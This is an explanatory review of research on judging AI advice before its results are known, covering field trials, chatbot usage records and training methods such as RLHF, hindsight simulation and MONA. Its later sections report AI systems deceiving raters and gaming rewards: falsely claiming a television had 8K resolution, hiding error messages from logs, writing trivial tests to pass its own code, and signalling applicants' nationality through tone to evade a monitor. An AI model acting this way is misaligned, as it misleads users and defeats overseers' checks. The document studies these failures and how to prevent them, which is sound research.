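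The researchers found no sign that the stronger owners asked better questions. The two groups asked about similar topics, in messages of similar length, and a statistical model could not predict an owner's group from the messages any better than chance. The assistant's answers were similar too. It offered three to five suggestions at a time, and the average owner accumulated about two dozen, far more than anyone could carry out. Otis and colleagues conclude that the groups differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out.

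Otis and colleagues looked for evidence in the owners' descriptions of what they had changed. High performers with the assistant were about 10 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention the AI, and they described more specific changes, such as a new source of power during blackouts. Low performers with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising more often, an increase of 12 points from a base of 41%. Otis and colleagues suggest that this generic advice lowered prices and raised costs without bringing in enough new customers.

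The researchers' own figures make that explanation less certain. Among high performers without the assistant, 55% mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 53% of low performers who had it, so the assistant only brought weaker businesses up to the level of stronger ones. Discounts may have been wrong for the weaker businesses, their owners may have handled them badly, or the harm may have come from something else. The researchers did not randomly assign individual suggestions, so the experiment can't show which advice was bad.

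One owner's messages show how hard it would be to tell why advice failed, even with the full story. A milk seller in the low-performing group asked what else to sell, and the assistant proposed five kinds of product. The seller picked other dairy products. The assistant advised asking customers what they wanted, finding a good supplier and starting with a small quantity. Some time later the seller wrote back that they had no reliable supplier and that customers did not like the new products. Later still, the seller reported that yoghurt had not worked. The idea or the yoghurt might have been poor, or the seller might have skipped the market research. The assistant did not ask what had gone wrong and listed five more ideas, starting with cheese, which the seller had already mentioned trying to add.

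By contrast, when the assistant suggested a more distinctive menu to a fast-food stall owner in the high-performing group, the owner objected that it would raise prices and drive away low-income customers. The assistant then proposed cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. These are only two conversations, and the overall similarity of the messages suggests that such objections were not particular to one group. But the stall owner knew the customers well enough to rule out a bad version of the plan before spending any money.

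Owners would also have struggled to notice that the assistant was hurting them. In the control group, average monthly profit rose by about 28% between the surveys before the experiment and those after it. Suppose a low performer's profit would have risen by the same proportion, from 100 to 128, but the AI's advice reduced that final figure by 10%. The owner would still see profit rise to about 115 and might well credit the AI. The loss is visible only in comparison with a control group, and only on average.

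The assistant's users in Kenya could choose freely among many suggestions. This may be why the results differ from those of earlier trials, which mostly used narrow writing or customer-service tasks and found that AI helped weaker workers most. However, there is some sign that stronger workers are also more critical of AI in such tasks. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a survey of customer-service staff at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, five months after a trial of an AI assistant. In the survey, 62% of the best performers agreed that the assistant was helpful, compared with 71% of the weakest. About half of the 35 top performers who left comments had concerns about its accuracy. The best performers may have been better at spotting errors or may have had less to gain from the help, and either would be a reasonable basis for a lower rating.

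The Kenyan experiment took place in 2023, and newer models might reply to the milk seller with a question about what went wrong with the yoghurt. The experiment's finding about selection would still matter, because more good ideas from an assistant do not help much if the user cannot tell which suit the business.

### Drivers who could compare forecasts with earnings

Results come faster in gig driving, where people use their own vehicles to carry passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers in four US cities a tool that recommended which hours to work and estimated what they would earn. Drivers used it on seven days over up to two weeks. At the end of each day, they compared their earnings with the estimate and rated their trust in the tool.

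Drivers felt that they had earned about as much as the tool estimated on 49% of days, more on 23% and less on 28%. Trust was higher on days when earnings seemed to match or exceed the estimate. This is what one would expect, but the published coefficients suggest that the effect was short-lived. On the five-point trust scale, the difference associated with a satisfactory day was

0.543 − 0.122 × day number,

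or about 0.42 on the first day, 0.06 on the fourth and slightly below zero on the fifth. (A separate effect of the exact dollar difference also faded.) Trust on disappointing days had caught up.

Drivers may have learned that one bad day is weak evidence about the tool, which would be sensible because their earnings vary so much. Disappointed drivers may also have dropped out. Only 33 of the 51 completed all seven days, and those who stayed may have been more patient with bad estimates. The study had too few people to distinguish these explanations well.

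Chen and colleagues also varied how the tool presented its estimates. Showing a range from a pessimistic figure to an optimistic one raised drivers' trust, although the researchers had expected it to lower trust by drawing attention to possible errors. Both estimates for each day and more cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. But the researchers counted drivers who didn't complete the next day's survey as not relying on the tool, so this measure mixes reliance with willingness to fill in surveys.

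The study comes closest to a real test of advice against later results, but drivers could test only the tool's forecast, not its recommendation. A driver who earned the estimated $150 on Friday evening learned that the estimate was good, but not whether Saturday morning would have paid better. Because the tool displayed an estimate for every hour of the week, even drivers who ignored its schedule could check its figures for the hours they worked.

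The tool was hardly an AI in today's sense. It averaged what other drivers had earned in the same hours of August 2023 and picked the best hours available, and the researchers deliberately did not emphasise to drivers that it used AI. People might react differently to a chatbot that could explain away a day of low earnings.

### Approval ratings and regret

Trials are expensive and follow a few hundred or a few thousand people. Companies that run chatbots have records of far more conversations, including users' ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could *disempower* users, meaning lead them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. An example is a user who repeatedly asks the AI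 what to text a romantic partner and seems to send its words unchanged.

The most common kind of severe case, which risked distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships or lifestyle, where advice is also hard to verify.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than average. But approval was below average for some of the conversations in which the user appeared to have acted on the AI's judgement. A possible but unproven explanation is that people like the advice when they receive it, then change their minds after acting on it and seeing the consequences. If so, the early ratings that developers use to train models would reward advice that people later regret taking.

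The comparison is partly circular, however. The researchers could not watch what users did, so they inferred it from what users wrote, including expressions of regret. Some users sent a message the AI had drafted, then returned to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Someone who has just written that is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. If regret helps put a conversation in the "acted" group, that group will have low ratings even if most people who act on the AI's advice are glad they did.

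Sharma and colleagues could also analyse only one conversation at a time, so they could learn about an outcome only if the user described it later in the same conversation. A user whose message to an old friend caused a quarrel may return for help, but one whose message went well has little reason to. The records would then contain a larger share of failures than actually occurred.

Luettgau and colleagues avoided this problem in their trial by asking everyone whether they had followed the advice. People who had acted on it rated it *higher* than those who had not. The two findings are compatible because most people in the trial discussed less troubling matters and the comparison groups were different. But they show that results depend heavily on whom researchers ask. In a cleaner test, researchers would take a random sample of people who had received advice, find out what each of them did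 without asking how they felt about it, and only then collect ratings.

Still, unlike averages, the regretful messages show that some people approve of an AI's help at first and later reject it for reasons of their own. They do not show how often this happens. Regret also does not prove that the advice was bad, because a person can regret a sound decision that turned out badly.

### How often people question an answer

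Before any results arrive, users can at least ask the AI what its advice is based on. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined how often users do this in two public collections of conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They paired 489,283 chatbot answers with the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could in principle check.

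An AI model sorted these responses into three kinds: *checking* (asking for a source or asking "Are you sure?"), *challenging* (disputing the answer or offering a correction), and *accepting* (carrying on). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and carried on after the rest.

That figure could understate or overstate how carefully people treat advice. The records do not show whether someone looked up the answer elsewhere or asked a doctor before carrying on. But the study also leaves out every answer to which the user did not reply, and for advice these may be the most important cases. For example, someone who asks which of two jobs to take, reads the recommendation and closes the window is not counted.

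Users also had little to inspect. Biswas and Lin found language that appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.3%. Their method for detecting such language also picked up false matches, and a small check suggested that about a third were wrong. Even after allowing for this, appeals to authority were about 16 times as common as web addresses. A phrase such as "studies show" can make advice sound verified at the moment when the user has least chance of verifying it. (Some of the chatbots displayed sources that the collections did not preserve, so users may have seen more than the records contain.)

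Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer ones, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common among requests for technical help (14%) than among requests for writing help (5%). One likely reason is that technical advice often produces a result within minutes. A user who runs the suggested code and gets an error can challenge the answer at once, and this would appear in the records as scrutiny even though it is outcome feedback.

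The order of the messages partly shows whether catching one problem makes people more careful. Users were 25 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but most of this gap came from differences between conversations. Within a single conversation, the change was close to zero in most of the analyses and at most about 8 points. This loosely fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that people who had just resisted several false arguments were no more sceptical of the same assistant afterwards. The fit is only loose because a user who asks for a source may get a good one, which is a good reason to be less careful.

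Experts seem to question AI's output at a broadly similar rate. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about one request in three by asking for clarification, checking or revision. For the same type of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. They may have known where the model was likely to fail, or it may have failed more often on those requests. Scientists can also ask for a revision without doubting the answer, so the two studies' figures are only roughly comparable.

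### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Scientists verify suggestions by running experiments, but AI can produce suggestions much faster than laboratories can test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. The scientists put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

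A growing backlog can lengthen the delay before anyone knows whether an idea was good, even if each experiment takes no longer than before. If a laboratory tests 10 hypotheses a month and has 20 waiting, a new one waits two months for its turn. With 60 waiting, it waits six months. Faster testing can prevent this, and for some of the quarter whose backlog shrank, AI may have increased the rate of testing more than the supply of ideas.

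The survey relied on scientists' impressions of their backlogs and had no comparison group without AI. Google employees led the research, and Google sells AI to scientists, though a growing backlog is not a particularly flattering result for the company. The scientists also reported a substantial need for ways to verify AI's output, which suggests that they do experience a shortage of testing.

Few laboratories will work through a long queue of hypotheses in order. Scientists will pick the most promising, perhaps with an AI's help, and leave the rest. The results will then cover only the hypotheses they chose. An AI that ranks hypotheses badly could still have a respectable record if most of those in the queue were good, because nobody would test the better ones it had put at the bottom.

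## Experiments in training AI on ratings given before or after the outcome

Developers train AI models on people's ratings, so today's ratings shape the advice that later users get. If people rate advice before they know how it turned out, a model may learn to give advice that sounds good instead of advice that works. Sharma and colleagues found hints of this problem in users' thumbs-up ratings of real conversations, but researchers cannot tell from usage records how training on such ratings affects a model. They can test this by training one copy of a model on ratings given before the outcome and another on ratings given after it.

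### How ratings train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of responses or conversations and pick the better one in each pair.
2. Developers use these choices to build a *reward model*, a program that gives every response a score. If two responses score *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance.
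3. Developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and learns from the comparisons themselves. Either way, whatever wins comparisons becomes more common.

An assistant can win comparisons by giving better advice or by making people expect more from the same advice. In the earlier two-step example, A yields 7 in total, while B yields 10 if the user gets the next step right and 2 otherwise, which averages 6 for a user with an even chance. Suppose one assistant recommends B and describes the next step as easy, so that the user puts the chance of success at 90% and expects 2 + 8 × 0.9 = 9.2. Another assistant honestly recommends A, from which the user expects 7. A user who compares the two recommendations before acting will prefer B,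 although A yields more on average.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, state the general rule. Call the gap between an assistant's rated value and its true value the evaluation error. A worse assistant can get the best rating only if

error of worse − error of better ≥ true value of better − true value of worse.

In the example, the errors are 9.2 − 6 = 3.2 and 7 − 7 = 0, and their difference of 3.2 is well above the true loss of 1. Raters' random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes that the assistant can cause do not, and training will teach the assistant to cause them.

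### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for ratings only after the rater has seen a simulated outcome. They define two quantities, both of which are the total reward a user can expect from what they do after the conversation. The *foresight value* is the total that the user expects, given what they believe when the conversation ends. The *hindsight value* is the total expected by a simulator with its own information about the world:

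foresight value = E[utility | user's beliefs after the conversation]

hindsight value = E[utility | simulator's beliefs about the world]

The foresight value is 9.2 for the user whom the first assistant persuaded to choose B. The hindsight value is 6 if the simulator's odds are correct.

The key condition is that what the assistant tells the user can affect the simulated outcome only by changing what the user does. If the user buys a television, the simulator estimates how well that television meets the user's needs without access to the conversation. When the simulator is a language model, developers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The assistant can still influence which television the user buys, but praising that television will not improve the simulated result.

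Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because nothing the assistant tells the user can make the simulator less accurate. For example, if the simulator estimates that a user has a 50% chance of getting the next step right when the real chance is 80%, it would value B at 6 instead of 8.4, and the assistant would learn to recommend A. That advice would be poor, but the assistant would have gained nothing by misleading the user.

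This protection has two gaps. An assistant could learn which options the simulator overrates and steer users towards them. The rater sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so an assistant's charm may still raise its rating.

### A shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser

Liang and colleagues tested their method on simulated conversations about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The user has a firm requirement and can choose one of three options or none. Each option has a price and eight features, and its description may confirm a feature, rule it out or leave it unspecified. The assistant sees the full descriptions, while the user has to ask about the features.

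The researchers scored each choice by its *true utility*:

- 0 if the user chooses nothing
- −1 if the chosen option fails the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid

In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C had it, but B's description did not give its resolution. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings correctly recommended C.

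| Choice | Price | 8K resolution | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438/1,860 = 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438/1,438 = 1 |
| None | – | – | 0 |

The score for B counts an unspecified feature as a failure, as the researchers seem to do. Before the television arrives, the customer who chose B believes they have bought an 8K set for $428 less than C costs, so they have good reason to prefer that shop's assistant. The preference should reverse once the customer learns the television's actual resolution.

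The assistants were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and the outcome, and chose the better of two conversations. It supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. It gave immediate ratings with no information about the outcome, and hindsight ratings after being shown whether the purchase met the requirement.

As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. These are the final results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1:

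| Training method | Ratings used for training | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a reward model | Hindsight, larger model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| With a reward model | Hindsight, assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight, larger model as simulator | 0.35 | 0.18 |

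Since only unsuitable purchases score below zero, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement and would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight training raised the average to 0.18, which is still only slightly better than never buying anything. The weaker simulator did nearly as well as the stronger one, which supports the argument that the simulator need not be perfect, at least in a task this simple.

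Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with restaurants and courses. The effects also spread to tasks outside the training. After the model was trained on the shopping task with immediate ratings, its accuracy at spotting made-up answers in a standard test fell from 57% to 50%, while after hindsight training it was 58%. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) retested models from these experiments and found that RLHF had made them systematically more indifferent to the truth.

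### How people rated the assistants

Simulated customers may not react as people do, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 US adults online. Each did one of ten shopping tasks with a version of Llama-3-8B trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, then chose whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this decision to measure regret.

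| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before the outcome, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that was much better for its customers. The early ratings were correlated with true utility for that assistant but not for the misleading one, so they were less informative about the assistant the company most needed to be warned about.

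Participants shopped for an assigned requirement and spent none of their own money. The whole study took about five minutes, so the "later" outcome came almost at once. The assistants were trained entirely on a model's ratings, and people tested only the finished versions. To check that model, the researchers asked 30 people to compare two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority every time. But ten scenarios are very few, and a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten.

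### Outcomes that a simulator can know

These experiments show what happens when an assistant can hide information, but they provide much less evidence about advice whose results do not exist yet. A television's resolution is fixed before anyone asks about it, so the simulator only has to report a fact that the assistant already has, without predicting chance events or later decisions. To rate advice on a career move, a simulator would have to predict years of someone's life, and its errors would affect every rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulations.

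They do prove a result about how far ahead a rater must see. Let γ be the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before, and suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. A rater who sees *N* steps of the outcome can misjudge the difference between two courses of action by at most

γ^(*N*+1) / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, the largest possible difference is 10 points. An immediate rating (*N* = 0) can miss 9 of those points, a rating after 10 steps about 3.1, and a rating after 50 steps about 0.05. We can use these figures to work out how many steps a good simulator must run, but they don't establish that anyone can build one.

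Hindsight about one purchase also doesn't show what would have happened with a different one. In another conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant, trained on hindsight ratings, mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The true utility was 770/950 = 0.81. The customer would learn that the racks were adjustable, but not that another model with adjustable racks was $180 less. The researchers also tried showing simulated customers full information about every option, which aligned ratings with true utility. Outside a simulation, nobody can give users that information about results that depend on future events.

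Real hindsight ratings would avoid the need for a simulator. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a system that asks people to rate an answer when they get it and reflect on it again after a related event. This captures real changes of mind, but the event does not prove that the person followed the advice or that the advice caused the result. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead describes training on predictions of several things users will do at various later times. Such methods are not yet the norm, and according to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), training on preferences still takes no account of delayed and cumulative consequences.

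### Raters who see only part of the work

Ratings can mislead even after the outcome if the rater cannot see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for AI assistants that do part of their work in the background. In its main example, an assistant installs software. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can keep error messages out of it.

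Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and no attempt is worth 0. A rater who sees the error message will value the result at −5. A rater who sees no message may think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, and so will value the result at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1. Hiding the error raises the assistant's rating by 4 points, although the installation failed in both cases.

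Lang and colleagues describe two faults in assistants trained on ratings. In *deceptive inflation*, an assistant earns a better rating by making raters overestimate its work more. In *overjustification*, an assistant does worse work to stop raters from underestimating it. For instance, it may fill the log with details the user does not want, to prove that it installed a package. They prove that if the top-rated assistant is not the best one, it must show at least one of these faults compared with the best one, as long as what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

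Training can partly correct for this if it takes into account what raters believed about the hidden part. In three of four small tests with simulated raters, this correction changed the final choice from a wrong one to the best one, though the researchers attributed one of those three results to luck. The correction also requires developers to know what raters believed, which they seldom do.

A second AI that reads the complete record can also help, and Li and colleagues report less deception when they include such a monitor in training. The monitor can use the record to catch a false claim about a television's resolution or a hidden error message, but not to check whether a career move will turn out well.

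### The case against training on outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that training AI on outcomes, which may seem to solve the problem of misleading early ratings, creates a risk of multi-step *reward hacking*. An AI engages in reward hacking when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In the multi-step form, an early action sets up a later one, for example by weakening the test that will decide the AI's reward. People may not recognise such a plan as harmful, particularly if the AI is more capable than they are.

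Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so it can teach such plans. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, instead uses

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much the step will help later. In the two-step example, if the overseer thinks the user has an 80% chance of getting the next step right, B's total is 0 + 8.4 = 8.4 and A's is 4 + 3 = 7, so the AI learns to recommend B. If the overseer puts the chance at 50%, B's total is only 6, and the AI learns to recommend A. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces optimal behaviour if the approval is ideal. If the approval reflects the results that an expert could expect to achieve from each point on, the AI does at least as well as that expert.

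In all three test environments, MONA received the same rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning. The only difference was that, under MONA, later rewards did not influence the training of earlier steps.

In the first, a language model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests but not for thorough ones. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.)

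In the second experiment, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. The monitor almost never detected this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

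The researchers once mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and under ordinary training it still hid the information. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality and that the monitor's penalty did not cause it to hide the information.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. Using the original experiment's published data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that an agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. An agent trained with MONA never cheated and played as intended in 99.9% of games.

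### Where the two proposals conflict

Hindsight simulation resembles a method that Farquhar and colleagues found unsafe. In another version of the loan test, they based approval of the rewritten application on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The first model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the fixed model responded to the signal with decisions that earned more reward. Short-sighted training did not prevent this when approval depended on outcomes, even if those outcomes were simulated.

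They list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The safest is for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves, and the least safe is to use real outcomes, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. In the fourth, an overseer completes the task in a simulator. Hindsight simulation most resembles this method because a simulated user acts on the assistant's words. The risk is that the assistant nudges the person completing the task into carrying out a harmful plan without realising it.

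This risk is small in the shopping experiments, where one conversation leads to one purchase and the test is whether the product has a feature. It would be greater for an adviser that sees the same person every week. For example, an assistant rewarded for users' satisfaction a year later might gradually teach them to expect less and so give high ratings in hindsight.

MONA does not address the problem that Liang and colleagues tried to solve. An assistant can make a false claim about a television in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot stop an assistant from telling people what they want to hear. An overseer who reads only the conversation might approve the recommendation of B as readily as the customer did. Approval is also a foresight rating, given by an overseer instead of the user, so the assistant still has an incentive to make its advice look better than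 it is. MONA therefore needs overseers who can check the facts and predict the consequences. For advice on careers or long illnesses, such overseers may be as hard to find as a good simulator.

Hindsight simulation may therefore be better when a simulator can reliably establish the result and the assistant has little influence over later events. MONA may be better when an AI could shape those events, or how people measure them, and an expert can judge each step. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep foresight ratings for future superhuman systems and to deal with single-step deception by other means, such as giving overseers better tools.

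The drawback of that choice is that an AI will not learn good strategies that its overseers fail to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended improving monitoring first. Models have become far more capable since then, which strengthens the case for MONA but also makes it harder to find qualified overseers.

Developers could train a model to supply the approval, but early results are not encouraging. When Heath replaced ideal approval in the camera game with approval from a trained model, the best agent never cheated but played as intended in only 11.9% of games. An agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat. These were small pilot runs with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might produce better play or bring the cheating back.

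## Tests of signals available when the advice is given

Users of an AI assistant usually have to act on its advice before any result arrives. When they get the advice, they can examine the AI's explanation, its stated confidence and its record on earlier cases, and they can ask the question again in a different way. Some judge the advice by whether it matches their own opinion, which helps only if that opinion is better than a guess. Early measures of the later result appear only after the decision.

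### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. An adaptation of one of their calculations shows how much verification can be worth. Suppose a person can solve 80% of a set of mazes alone, while an AI draws a valid path for only 10% of them. The person traces each path, accepts it if it is valid and otherwise solves the maze alone. If the AI's successes are no easier for the person than the other mazes, the person will get

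0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

of the mazes right. Even a very bad adviser helps a little when people can check its answers, whereas someone who followed this one blindly would get 10% right.

Suppose an AI predicts that the police will arrest a defendant again within three years, and explains that the defendant's age and earlier arrests counted most. A judge can confirm both facts without learning whether the forecast is right, because people with the same age and record go on to do different things. Fok and Weld point out that a plausible explanation can reassure the user when the AI is wrong, and a bad explanation can lead the user to reject a correct answer. Occasionally an explanation exposes a serious fault, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung.

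Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies in which people made decisions with an AI that explained its answers. In their judgement, five of the explanations allowed verification, and in all five cases the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 teams did so, and in those three cases people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores did too. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. The five successes involved mazes and questions with existing answers, such as trivia, and none required waiting for an event.

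An explanation can let users check parts of a recommendation before its results are known. If an AI recommends a job because the company is growing and the commute is short, the user can check both claims today, but not whether the job will suit them in five years.

One reply to Fok and Weld is that *faithful* explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its answers, may teach people about the system over time. They accept this and limit their argument to isolated decisions. A doctor who reads 50 explanations from a treatment model might notice that it never considers kidney disease, and overrule it for patients with that condition. She could notice this without seeing any outcomes, but she would need medical knowledge to see that it mattered. The reply is therefore strongest for experts. Fok and Weld did not test it, and the speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues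 give it little support, since explanations there had no reliable effect on how much weight people gave the AI's predictions.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is an AI's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Scores are *calibrated* if answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the example of a model that forecasts rain with 90% confidence when it rains on only 70% of those days. The model is overconfident by 20 points at that level. A common summary, the *expected calibration error*, averages such gaps and gives more weight to levels with more forecasts. If a model makes 100 forecasts at 90%, of which 70 come true, and 300 at 60%, of which 180 come true, the error is

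(100/400) × 0.20 + (300/400) × 0 = 0.05.

Calibrated scores are not necessarily useful. If it rains on half of all days, a model that gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide on which days to take an umbrella.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how much the match between confidence and correctness matters to users. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a suggestion with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to half the puzzles. Its confidence matched its correctness on eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

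After people saw the suggestions, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching confidence. It rose by 2 points on those with reversed confidence, a gain that could be due to chance. Reversed confidence led people to follow more wrong suggestions and reject more right ones. The researchers' index of rejecting right suggestions was 0.54 with matching confidence and 6.29 with reversed confidence. A value above 1 means that people who started with a wrong answer rejected the right suggestion more often than they accepted it.

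The matching scores, which Fregosi and colleagues call "well-calibrated", were more accurate than calibration requires. An AI with calibrated scores is still wrong on one in ten answers given with 90% confidence, and each of those errors would have counted as miscalibrated in this experiment. The 20-point gain therefore shows the value of confidence labels that are never misleading, which real systems cannot provide. Each puzzle also had the same label for every participant, so differences in difficulty between puzzles may explain part of the gain.

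Smaller corrections may make no difference to users. Nizri and colleagues showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and asked 175 others to judge loan applications. Calibrating the models cut the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But people's decisions followed the calibrated forecasts about as closely as the original ones, and their trust did not differ noticeably. Each person saw only 20 cases, too few to reveal an error of this size.

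People followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers exaggerated the calibrated probabilities, for example by reporting 80% as 90%. The exaggeration was meant to offset a tendency to treat very high probabilities as lower than they are. However, the exaggerated probabilities were no longer calibrated, and following a forecast more closely does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

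Late results create a more basic problem for calibration, because developers need past outcomes to calibrate forecasts. One simple method, *binning*, groups old forecasts by score and replaces each score with the share of its group that came true. If 70 of 100 forecasts at 90% came true, the next 90% forecast becomes 70%. The other standard methods also learn from cases with known results. By the calculation used earlier to compare two advisers, an ideal learner would need about 19 results to be 95% sure that 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time. If the true rate were 85%, it would need about 240, with a separate set of results for each level of confidence.

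The correction can also go out of date. Suppose a lender uses completed five-year loans to calibrate a model that predicts repayment. A score of 70% reflects loans that began at least five years ago. If a recession lowers the true repayment rate for loans with that score to 50%, the model will still score them at 70% until the lender has enough results from newer loans. A weather service could detect a similar change within weeks.

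### Accuracy on earlier cases

An AI's *stated accuracy* is the figure its developers report from their own tests, and its *observed accuracy* is how often it has been right in actual use. Yin and colleagues (2019) found that both affect people's trust. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) compared these two figures with confidence scores. They asked 1,224 people to use a model's help to make 40 predictions about speed dates. At the start, participants learned that the model had been right either 60% or 90% of the time in earlier tests. After 20 predictions, they learned that it had been right on either 11 or 19 of them. The model's confidence scores were all either between 50% and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

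Everyone saw the same model predictions for the last 20 dates. When people disagreed with the model, those who had observed higher accuracy switched to its prediction more often, by 0.75 standard deviations. The effect of stated accuracy was only 0.19 standard deviations, and high stated accuracy increased switching only if observed accuracy was also high. Higher confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right but did not reliably make them switch.

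Relying on a record of only 20 cases was reasonable in this experiment, although Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people relied on it too heavily. A model that is right 60% of the time is about 3,000 times as likely to get exactly 11 of 20 right as one that is right 90% of the time. People who had heard that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it get 11 right therefore had good reason to doubt that the figure applied to these cases. Twenty cases would not be enough, however, to distinguish 80% accuracy from 75%.

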